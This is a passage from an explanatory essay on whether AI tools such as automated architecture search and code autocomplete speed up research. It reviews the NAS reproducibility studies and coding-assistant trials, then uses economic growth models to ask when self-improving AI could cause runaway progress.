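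Others then tested how much the controllers contributed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noted that recent methods had been compared with very weak random baselines. ENAS, a leading method, had been compared with one random design, and its rival DARTS with eight on the language test and 24 on the image test. Li and Talwalkar tested random search more thoroughly. One version trained many random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. It evaluated more than 300 designs on the language test and 700 on the image test. Another version used weight sharing, a technique from ENAS and DARTS in which all the candidates share one set of parameters, which avoids training each one from scratch.

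| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, tournament | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search, weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| ENAS, as published | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| Best average or single result listed for human designs | 2.31% | 54.4 |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, and lower numbers are better in both columns. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the ENAS error comes from its best run while the errors for DARTS and random search are averages over ten runs, and the human-designed image network has several times as many parameters as the others. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing search on the language test, the perplexity rose to 56.5, so luck could account for most of these gaps.

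On the language task, an older human design did better than the one found in the original experiment. Zoph and Le's search had reached a perplexity of 62.4, well below the previous record of 66.0. Li and Talwalkar list 57.3 for an LSTM, a human design from 1997, trained with a better method that other researchers had found. The LSTM had fewer than half as many parameters as Zoph and Le's model.

Their paper also shows how much this research depended on shared code, since they built their experiments on code the DARTS team released. But of 12 recent papers on architecture search at leading conferences, half did not include the search code, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

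In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) ran a broader test of eight search methods on five sets of images. They compared the designs each method found with designs drawn at random from the same search space, and trained both groups in the same way. They then calculated the percentage by which each method improved on the average random design. The average improvement across the 40 results was about 0.1%, and 13 of the results were negative. Only one method beat the random designs on all five sets.

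The training method mattered much more than the search. On CIFAR-10, the most elaborate training recipe beat the simplest by over three percentage points, while the best search gained 0.69. Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the search space that most of these methods used. The worst reached 96.2% accuracy and the best 97.6%. The people who defined the space had already excluded the bad designs, which left little for a search to improve.

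These tests suggest that many of the published gains attributed to automatic search came from the people who had set it up. But they covered only methods that needed less than four GPU-days per search, and mostly small image datasets, so they don't show that the much larger early searches were no better than chance.

### Which discoveries reached leading models?

Improving the models that people go on to build matters more than winning a benchmark, and in image recognition some discoveries made by automated search did both. The best known is EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google published in 2019. Tan and Le used an automated search to find a small network, then enlarged it with their own rule for increasing its depth, width and image resolution together. The largest version was more than eight times smaller than the best earlier network of similar accuracy. EfficientNet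 became a common choice for image recognition, but its success was due to the scaling rule as well as the search.

Of the functions and designs found by automated search, Swish is probably the most widely adopted in language models, which became the centre of AI research. Ramachandran and colleagues found it by automatically searching combinations of simple functions. Replacing ReLU, the usual activation function, with Swish raised the ImageNet accuracy of two image networks by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points. Swish was less novel than it seemed, because when its parameter β is 1 it is identical to a function that other researchers had already proposed. The Google researcher Noam Shazeer later combined Swish with a gate, which multiplies Swish's output by a second set of numbers computed from the same input. The combination, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

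Swish probably doesn't deserve much of the credit for SwiGLU. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many activation functions in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The table gives the loss, a measure of prediction error, at the end of training.

| Activation function | Without a gate | With a gate |
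|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 | 1.803 |
| GELU | 1.838 | 1.792 |
| Sigmoid | 1.867 | 1.814 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 1.789 |
| None | – | 1.798 |

Swish on its own did slightly worse than ReLU, the function it was meant to replace. The gate, which people had invented, improved every activation function, and a gate with no activation function came within 0.009 of SwiGLU.

The same study included the Evolved Transformer, which an earlier automatic search at Google had produced. Its loss was 1.863, worse than the ordinary Transformer's 1.838, although it used about a tenth less computation. But people had designed nearly all of the 40 or more changes in the study, and most of those brought no meaningful improvement either. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques whether the study's implementations were correct, and all six who replied said they were. The changes that did help were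 often minor, or they added parameters or computation, or they came from the codebase that the study used. Failure to transfer was therefore a problem for machine-learning research in general, including automatic search.

Primer seemed to do better. The search tested 25,000 variants, and two of the changes it found accounted for most of the gains. One squared the output of ReLU, and the other added a small filter that mixes neighbouring words inside attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. So and colleagues reported that a Primer model with 500 million parameters reached the same quality as the original T5 design with 4.2 times less computation. The search also produced changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and people had to remove them.

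Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested the squared ReLU and other newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the squared ReLU raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of changes tested. At 3 billion parameters the gain was 0.9 points, but from a single run. The test does not refute Primer's larger claim, because it left out the filter and its baseline already used SwiGLU. It does suggest that by 2026 the squared ReLU added little to what people had found by other means.

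Lion is an optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into adjustments of the parameters. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it by evolving short programs. In each round, the search copied a successful program, made a random change, such as inserting or deleting a line, and tested the result on a small training task. A complete search took about 3,000 days of processing time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Lion needs less memory than the usual optimiser, AdamW, because it stores one running average for each parameter instead of two. It reduced the computation for training some image models by a factor of up to five, and Google uses it in the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

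On some large language data sets, though, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between Lion and AdamW. Later tests suggest caution about claims for any optimiser, whether designed by people or found by automated search. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tested rivals to AdamW that were said to make training 1.4 to 2 times faster. When AdamW and its rivals were all properly tuned, the speed-up fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest optimisers in their tests, such as Muon and Soap, all adjust whole matrices of parameters together. Lion, which adjusts each parameter separately, was not among them.

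AutoML gave researchers some useful components, and one or two of them became common. No one has been able to measure any effect they had on the pace of the field.

### People drew the search space

A search can only find what its search space contains. Earlier searches for optimisers fixed how an optimiser tracks its running averages. Lion's way of tracking them is essential to its design, so those searches could not have found it however long they ran. Chen and colleagues had to widen the search space to find it. Their search still could not find better training data or a different network, because its programs described only an optimiser. Primer's programs likewise described only the network.

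Good designs are extremely rare in a much wider search space. Chen and colleagues tried over 2 million random programs, and the best was still far worse than AdamW. In the space that So and colleagues used for Primer, 78% of random programs the same length as a Transformer broke down within five minutes of training. Both teams therefore started the search from a human design, AdamW for Chen and colleagues and the Transformer for So and colleagues. These searches still relied on people's best existing designs, just as searches in narrow spaces relied on people to do most of the work beforehand.

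Automated search could contribute more when the search space was wide. The evolutionary search that found Lion did much better than random search or tuning the constants in AdamW, even when these were given four times as much computation. By contrast, most of the controllers that Yang and colleagues tested were no real improvement on random search. But the evolutionary search scored programs on small tasks that took 20 minutes on one chip, while the real tasks were sometimes more than 10,000 times larger. In half of 50 runs, programs soon began to get better at the small tasks and worse at larger ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, treats it as an open question whether a rule discovered on small models will work in full-scale training.

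Recent papers describe classical AutoML as a set of specialised methods that depend too heavily on the choice of search space. *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026) finds that existing methods are fragile when the search space changes, and that the field still lacks a general-purpose framework. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a trade-off: narrow spaces yield only variants of known mechanisms, while unrestricted code search produces many invalid programs. According to *GenAutoML* (2026), the field has been moving from fixed search spaces to language models that write and revise code, as agents such as Google's AlphaEvolve do. All three papers present replacements for the older methods, so the researchers had a reason to stress the faults. However, the 2019 tests support the same criticism, and the people who ran them had no language-model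 system to promote.

### A better image classifier was not a better searcher

For AutoML to speed up its own progress, its discoveries would have had to improve the next search. NASNet could label photographs more accurately than any earlier network, but an image classifier cannot choose the filters and connections of another network, a task handled by the controller.

Zoph and Le's language experiment came closest to closing this loop. It produced a new recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that processes a sequence step by step. The controller was itself a recurrent network that produced a sequence of choices, so in principle Zoph and Le could have rebuilt it with the better cell. They added the cell to TensorFlow for anyone to use, but Zoph and colleagues still used an ordinary LSTM as the controller for the NASNet search a year later.

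A better controller would not have helped much. In the NASNet search space, random choices did almost as well as the controller's, which left little room for improvement. Almost all of the compute went to training the candidate networks, and very little to running the controller.

The computation needed for a search fell from 22,400 GPU-days in 2016 to 2,000 for NASNet and about five for DARTS. This is a very large gain for three years, even allowing for faster chips and for trial runs that some papers left out. But the savings came mainly from people, who thought of searching for a small cell instead of a whole network and of letting candidates share their parameters. If the searches had improved themselves at this rate, AutoML would be a strong counterexample to the argument from earlier tools. Although searches came to need thousands of times less computation, the designs they found were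 only slightly more accurate than before.

The search for Lion built on its own results to a limited extent. When progress levelled off after about 300,000 programs, Chen and colleagues started another round from the best program so far, which brought a further improvement. Each round used the same random changes and the same way of choosing winners, so finding a better optimiser improved the next round's starting point but not the search method.

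## How much did code autocomplete speed up programmers?

Code autocomplete helps with something nearly every programmer does, while AutoML took over a job that only machine-learning researchers have. There is also better evidence about autocomplete's effects, because researchers have run several randomised trials of it and the assistants that followed it. Nobody seems to have run one of FORTRAN or PyTorch.

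The best-known autocomplete tool is Copilot, made by GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. GitHub opened it to testers in June 2021 and to the public a year later. Copilot used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on public code, to predict how the programmer's code was likely to continue, and the editor showed the prediction in grey. A comment in plain English, such as "sort customers by date of last order", could also prompt a suggestion, sometimes for a whole function. The early versions did not run the code they suggested, so the programmer had to check whether it worked.

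Copilot saved programmers some typing and some searching for examples online. They still had to decide what to build, track down bugs, review one another's code and go to meetings. They also had the new task of reading Copilot's suggestions, most of which they rejected. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at Microsoft accepted about a quarter of them. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted a third.

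### The trials

The most famous result comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers, asked each to write a toy web server in JavaScript, and let 45 of them, chosen at random, use Copilot. The server had to read a request for a file and return either the file or an error code. Everyone got a skeleton program and twelve automatic tests. The pay ranged from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, or 55.8% less time with Copilot.

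This became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews, but every later study that extended the work to a broader population has found a smaller effect. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The task also suited the tool very well, because public code contains many small web servers for a model to learn from.

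Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google (2024) adapted the same task to be closer to their fellow engineers' daily work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 96 Google engineers were given ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and asked to add a service that logs messages. Half of them could use three internal AI tools: autocomplete, a feature that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and another that edits code based on written instructions. Engineers with the tools took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the study estimated that the tools reduced the time taken by 21%, but the interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

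Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work instead of a set task. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before their colleagues. The main measure was the number of pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for others to review) each developer completed in a week. Across 4,867 developers, those who took up Copilot completed 26% more, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

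The 26% estimate needed an extra step, because many developers who were offered Copilot did not use it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the group with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. The published estimates imply that the share of developers who had adopted Copilot was, on average over those weeks, only about 18 percentage points higher in the group with access. If the offer made no difference to people who did not take it up, the effect on those who did was 3.9 / 0.18, or about 22%. The 26% figure is different because it covers a longer period and gives more weight to the weeks when adoption differed most. Dividing by such a small share also magnifies any error. Across Microsoft and Accenture, developers with access completed 4.7% more pull requests before adjusting for adoption, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second Accenture experiment,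 which the company abandoned after large layoffs, gave an estimate of a 39% fall, with an even larger error. Including it would lower the 26% to 21%.

METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, found that tasks took experienced developers 19% longer when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A typical project had over a million lines of code. Nearly every task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI.

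This trial went beyond autocomplete. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an early agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Their tools were more advanced than those in the other three trials, so outdated technology cannot explain why they did worst.

Expressing every result as uplift, a person's output with the tool divided by their output without it, makes the trials easier to compare. Someone who spends 55.8% less time on each task can do 1 / (1 − 0.558), or about 2.3, times as many tasks in the same total time.

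| Trial | Tools | Work | Result | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | A toy web server | 55.8% less time | 2.3 (1.3 to 9.1) |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more pull requests | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.46) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own tools, 2024 | A set task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time | 1.27 (0.97 to 1.67) |
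| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, 2025 | Real tasks in familiar projects | 19% more time | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |

On this scale, the company experiments and the Google trial have almost identical results. The interval for the web server trial also extends down to 1.3, so the first three trials are compatible with an uplift of about 1.3 for everyone, and METR's result is the outlier.

### Why the results differ

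*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the contrast between the web-server trial and METR's to task complexity. Complexity probably explains part of it, but Google's task was fairly complex too, and AI seems to have helped there. Unlike METR's developers, Google's engineers didn't know the code. A tool that can guess what belongs in a set of files helps a newcomer a lot, but a developer who has made 1,500 changes to a project often already knows what to write. Within METR's trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best, and they complained that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. At Microsoft, Copilot raised recent hires' output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving colleagues' output by 8% to 13%, though the differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

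Checking the output also took time. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of developers' screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it, on top of writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, so much of that effort went into code they didn't use. METR's developers also had to satisfy projects with strict rules on style, testing and documentation, whereas the freelancers with the web server were done once their code passed twelve tests.

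The measured speedup also depends on the measure of output. The number of pull requests can rise because people divide the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI. When they could use it, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was expected to take, yet they took longer to finish. Counting lines would have made this slowdown look like a large gain. It would also have made FORTRAN look like a step backwards, because FORTRAN programs needed fewer lines.

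Amdahl's law could explain much of why Copilot sped up the web-server task more than ordinary company work. If writing code takes up a third of a developer's week and Copilot makes all of it 2.26 times as fast, as in the web-server trial, the overall speedup would be 1 / (0.667 + 0.333/2.26), or 1.23. That is close to what the companies found, though the one third is an assumption.

### From individuals to projects and companies

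Extra code is of little use to a project until it is merged. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) used GitHub's internal records to compare projects whose developers used Copilot in 2021 and 2022 with similar projects where nobody did. Copilot use was associated with 5.9% more code contributions per project. More than half of that increase came from a 3.4% rise in the number of contributors, while contributions per person rose by 2.1%. Agreeing on contributions and merging them took 8% longer, as more people joined longer discussions about the code. Even so, the projects had a net gain in contributions merged promptly.

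The 2.1% is far below the 26% in the company experiments, but it comes from volunteers, and the average probably includes many people who did not use Copilot. The increase in contributors is similar to what happened at General Motors, where FORTRAN brought in people who had never programmed.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through several generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the small changes that programmers save as they work, by 40%. With agents, the cumulative increase reached 180%. Released software increased much less than commits did. App stores received moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

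The 40% may itself be too high, because it comes from matching adopters with similar developers, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to write more code. In the randomised company experiments, the estimated rise in commits was 14%, and the upper end of the interval was 33%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. Economists' standard formula shows what it implies if both count equally at the start:

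output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI's effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even if A grows without limit, output rises by no more than 26% in total, because H stays at 1. The equal weights are only an illustration.

Evidence from whole companies is weaker. According to *Vibe Coding*, when the 2024 DORA report surveyed tens of thousands of developers, most people expected gains for individual developers, but organisations' software delivery was already getting slower and less stable. Many other things changed in those years, so the survey cannot show that AI caused the decline.

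### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

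METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because more developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also made developers choosier.

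For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI shortens seven of them by 4% and the other three by 80%, the total falls from 100 hours to 73, a saving of 27%. But if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The original slowdown and the earlier Copilot trials are therefore poor guides to current tools.

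A small experiment in the spring of 2025 compared Copilot with a newer kind of tool, the coding agent. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, asked 20 students who regularly used Copilot to solve problems with it and with OpenHands, an open-source agent that was new to them. The problems included fixing bugs in large open-source libraries and collecting data from the web. The students solved 25% of them correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of the student's own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working, the total was 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot.

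The agent's advantage was that it got more tasks done and freed the user's time. A trial that timed tasks from start to finish would not have measured either benefit. But most of the students found Copilot's output easier to understand than the agent's. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers spent 22.4% of their time checking autocomplete suggestions, and suspect that checking an agent's work takes even longer.

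### Felt and measured speed

Before each task in METR's first trial, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected on average to need 76 with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed about 80, but the measured time was 119. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI. Economists and machine-learning experts did no better, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

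The freelancers who wrote the web server, by contrast, underestimated the gain, guessing 35% when the measured saving was 55.8%. But the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped them. In both trials, people's guesses may have reflected what they had heard about the tools more than their experience of using them.

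People can also like a tool that saves them very little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. These engineers were hardly exaggerating, but across the literature, self-reports are more favourable than measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and found that opinions about AI assistants were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results. The papers used 187 different measures, so it is hard to say how much self-reports exaggerate the benefits.

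Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their current AI tools. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Low-value extras, such as a quickly built data dashboard, may explain part of the gap. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. AI companies also use staff surveys to track what agents add to their research, so the same doubts apply to some of the gains they reported in 2026.

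The best estimate is that autocomplete sped up programmers who chose to use it by a factor of about 1.25, with a larger gain for newcomers to a piece of code and perhaps none for experts in it. By comparison, FORTRAN cut the cost of a job at General Motors by a factor of 2.5. There is little evidence that the gain from autocomplete kept growing after programmers adopted it. In the company experiments, developers completed about 32% more pull requests both in their first three months with Copilot and later. These estimates have wide margins of error, and a comparison that did not rely on randomisation suggested that the gain grew with practice, from 2% to 11%. Either pattern fits a one-time gain that people take a few months to realise in full.

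## Why did none of these tools set off runaway progress?

FORTRAN and Copilot both let people do more work, but there is little sign that either gain kept growing by itself. A simple economic model of research explains how a very useful tool can have such a limited effect and gives an exact condition for runaway progress. The economist Charles Jones published the basic version in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues start their analysis of AI from it.

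### A model of research

The model describes how quickly researchers improve a technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (mL)^λ

- A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises each year.
- L is labour, the number of researchers.
- m is the tool's multiplier. It is 1 without the tool, and 5 if the tool lets each researcher do the work of five.
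- λ (lambda) is the return to more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team can improve the technology by the same percentage every year for ever. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the technology doubles.

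Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which the technology improves each year:

growth rate = (mL)^λ / A^β

Growth depends on research effort divided by difficulty, so it stays steady only if effort rises as fast as difficulty.

The simplest case has a fixed number of researchers, with λ and β both equal to 1. Suppose the technology starts at 100 and the researchers add 10 points a year, which is 10% growth at first. Then a tool makes them five times as productive, so they add 50 points a year.

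| Years since the tool arrived | Level without the tool | Growth rate | Level with the tool | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 120 | 8.3% | 200 | 25% |
| 8 | 180 | 5.6% | 500 | 10% |
| 40 | 500 | 2.0% | 2,100 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 0.9% | 5,100 | 1.0% |

Growth is five times faster at first, but it falls back to its old rate of 10% after eight years, when the technology has risen fivefold. That rise would have taken 40 years without the tool. In the long run, the tool is extremely valuable because it makes the technology almost five times as advanced as it would have been, but growth is about as slow as it would have been anyway. Growth starts to fall as soon as the tool arrives, so someone who saw the technology double in two years might think that progress was running away when it was already slowing down.

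For other values of λ and β, the growth rate returns to its starting value once A has risen by a factor of m^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r. With a fivefold tool (m = 5), the burst of faster growth lasts until the technology has improved 25-fold if r is 2, but only about 2.2-fold if r is 0.5.

One tool therefore speeds up growth temporarily, but a regular supply of new tools can keep growth going. Suppose the technology stands at 50 and researchers add 10 points in the first year, which is 20% growth. If a new tool each year makes them 20% more productive, they add 12 points in the second year and 14.4 in the third. The technology grows by 20% each year, from 50 to 60, 72 and 86.4. If no more tools arrive after that, growth falls to 16.7% in the fourth year and 14.3% in the fifth.

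This is the arithmetic behind Karpathy's "everything plus 20%". Hiring 20% more people has the same effect as making the tools 20% better, because the model multiplies m by L. In both cases the increase has to come from outside the model, and growth accelerates only if each increase is larger than the last.

### When the technology improves the tool

Runaway progress becomes possible when the technology that people are improving is also the tool they use. In the model, this means replacing the fixed multiplier with

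m = A^θ

where θ (theta) is the feedback strength. If the technology improves by 1%, researchers become about θ percent more productive. The growth rate is then

growth rate = L^λ × A^(λθ − β)

Whether growth slows, stays steady or runs away depends on the exponent of A. If λθ is less than β, each improvement makes the next one harder by more than it helps, so growth slows. If the two are equal, growth is steady. Progress runs away only if λθ is greater than β, or equivalently if θr > 1.

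The table shows how long each doubling of the technology takes when λ and β are both 1. The first doubling takes ten years in every row.

| Feedback strength | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 years | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In the bottom row, the technology would double infinitely many times in about 34 years. No real technology could do that, so at least one of the constants would have to change first. The condition describes where growth is heading only while the constants stay the same.

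Feedback below the threshold still makes a one-time gain larger. With λ and β at 1, a tool that gives a fivefold gain eventually improves the technology about sixfold if the feedback strength is 0.1, and 25-fold if it is 0.5. A technology can therefore help improve itself for decades, with large benefits, without setting off runaway progress.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up the routes through which better technology affects research. In the direct route, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, with strength 1 − β. The other route goes through the tool, with strength λθ. Growth accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1, that is, if λθ is greater than β.

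They also show that the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link is enough to keep the whole loop weak. If a 1% better algorithm makes an AI system 0.5% more capable, research effort rises by half as much as capability, and discoveries rise by half as much as effort, then the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

The links also do not stay equally strong. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving one part of a technology but not another. If two stages of a process each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Growth may accelerate for a while, but it stalls once the stage that AI cannot improve uses nearly all the computing power.

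*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* separates the speed of progress from the feedback even more clearly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI, which works much like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a better AI system could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how fast further progress gets harder. In the notation above, χa corresponds to λθ and σ to β. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is greater than 1, and the effect dies away if R is less than 1.

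Neither the number of researchers nor their starting productivity appears in this formula. Higher starting productivity speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying, as the fivefold tool did in the first table. Evidence that a technology makes people two or five times as productive therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold it is on. Knowing whether each new version makes the next one easier to produce would be more informative.

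Burtsev illustrates the difference with invented scenarios for AI development. In one, rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the reference case but are slow to learn from one another. In another, an open network of developers puts in 20% less effort but shares improvements readily. The rival blocs reach general AI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.75 for the open network. But they then need another 4.5 years to reach superintelligence, while the open network needs 2.8.

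A technology could also pass the threshold without anyone noticing, because improvements take time to lead to better research. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow at a rate of at most ln(R) divided by this delay. If R is 1.2 and the delay is ten years, the limit is about 1.8% a year, which would be very hard to see in software productivity data. With a delay of six months, the limit would be 36% a year. The lack of a visible explosion after FORTRAN is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and it is more useful to look at how the feedback worked.

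### A compiler that compiles itself

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought AI might improve itself extremely fast, used the compiler as an example of feedback that does not lead to runaway progress. A compiler looks like a good candidate for strong feedback because it makes programs faster and is itself a program. Yudkowsky's argument appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts.

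Suppose programmers have written an optimising compiler in its own language, and they start with a slow copy of it. They use the slow copy to translate the compiler's source code, which gives them a fast copy. Then they use the fast copy to translate the same source code again. An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so the fast copy produces the same output as the slow one, only sooner. The second translation therefore produces the same fast copy, and so does every later one.

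Yudkowsky noticed an exception, since some compilers might search for improvements until they run out of time, and a faster copy could search further. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. In the second round it searches 20% more and ends up 24% faster than the original. Each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before, so the third brings the total to 24.8%, and it never passes 25%. Yudkowsky called even this unrealistic, because it assumes that extra searching is always as productive as the first searches were.

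People have to think of new optimisations to make a compiler much better. A faster compiler helps them a little, because they spend less time waiting for it. Most earlier tools similarly sped up one task, while people still had to do the rest of the research.

Amdahl's law shows why this kind of feedback is weak and gets weaker. If a technology speeds up one task, its feedback strength at any moment is the share of working time that the task still takes. Suppose a task takes half of researchers' time and becomes ten times faster. The task now takes 5% of the original working time and all the work together takes 55%, so the task's share has fallen to 9%. Making the task another 1% faster would raise research productivity by only about 0.09%. The table assumes that the task speeds up in step with the technology, which overstates the feedback from most earlier tools.

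| Speed of the task | Research speed if the task took half the time | Feedback strength | Research speed if it took 90% of the time | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.3 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 0.09 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.0 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 0.08 |

The feedback from a tool like this weakens as the tool improves, because the better it gets at its task, the less anyone gains from improving it further. Even a tool that initially handles 90% of the work ends up with hardly any feedback unless it also takes over other tasks. Some earlier tools had almost no feedback from the start. Architecture search, for example, produced image classifiers, which could not help with the search.

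Even a program that can rewrite its own methods may have too little feedback to set off runaway progress. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which solved problems using rules of thumb and could change those rules, including the rules for changing rules. It replaced "investigate extreme cases", for example, with "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became the champion without ever having played against a person. But its improvements led to too few new ones, and it stalled even though Lenat helped it weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko lacked the abstract knowledge that people use to search efficiently. Lenat had his own explanation, which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found quite plausible, and Hanson criticised Yudkowsky for ignoring it.

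### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Hanson had started the debate in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company planned to use a set of tools that could improve one another, and to keep the improvements secret until it was productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

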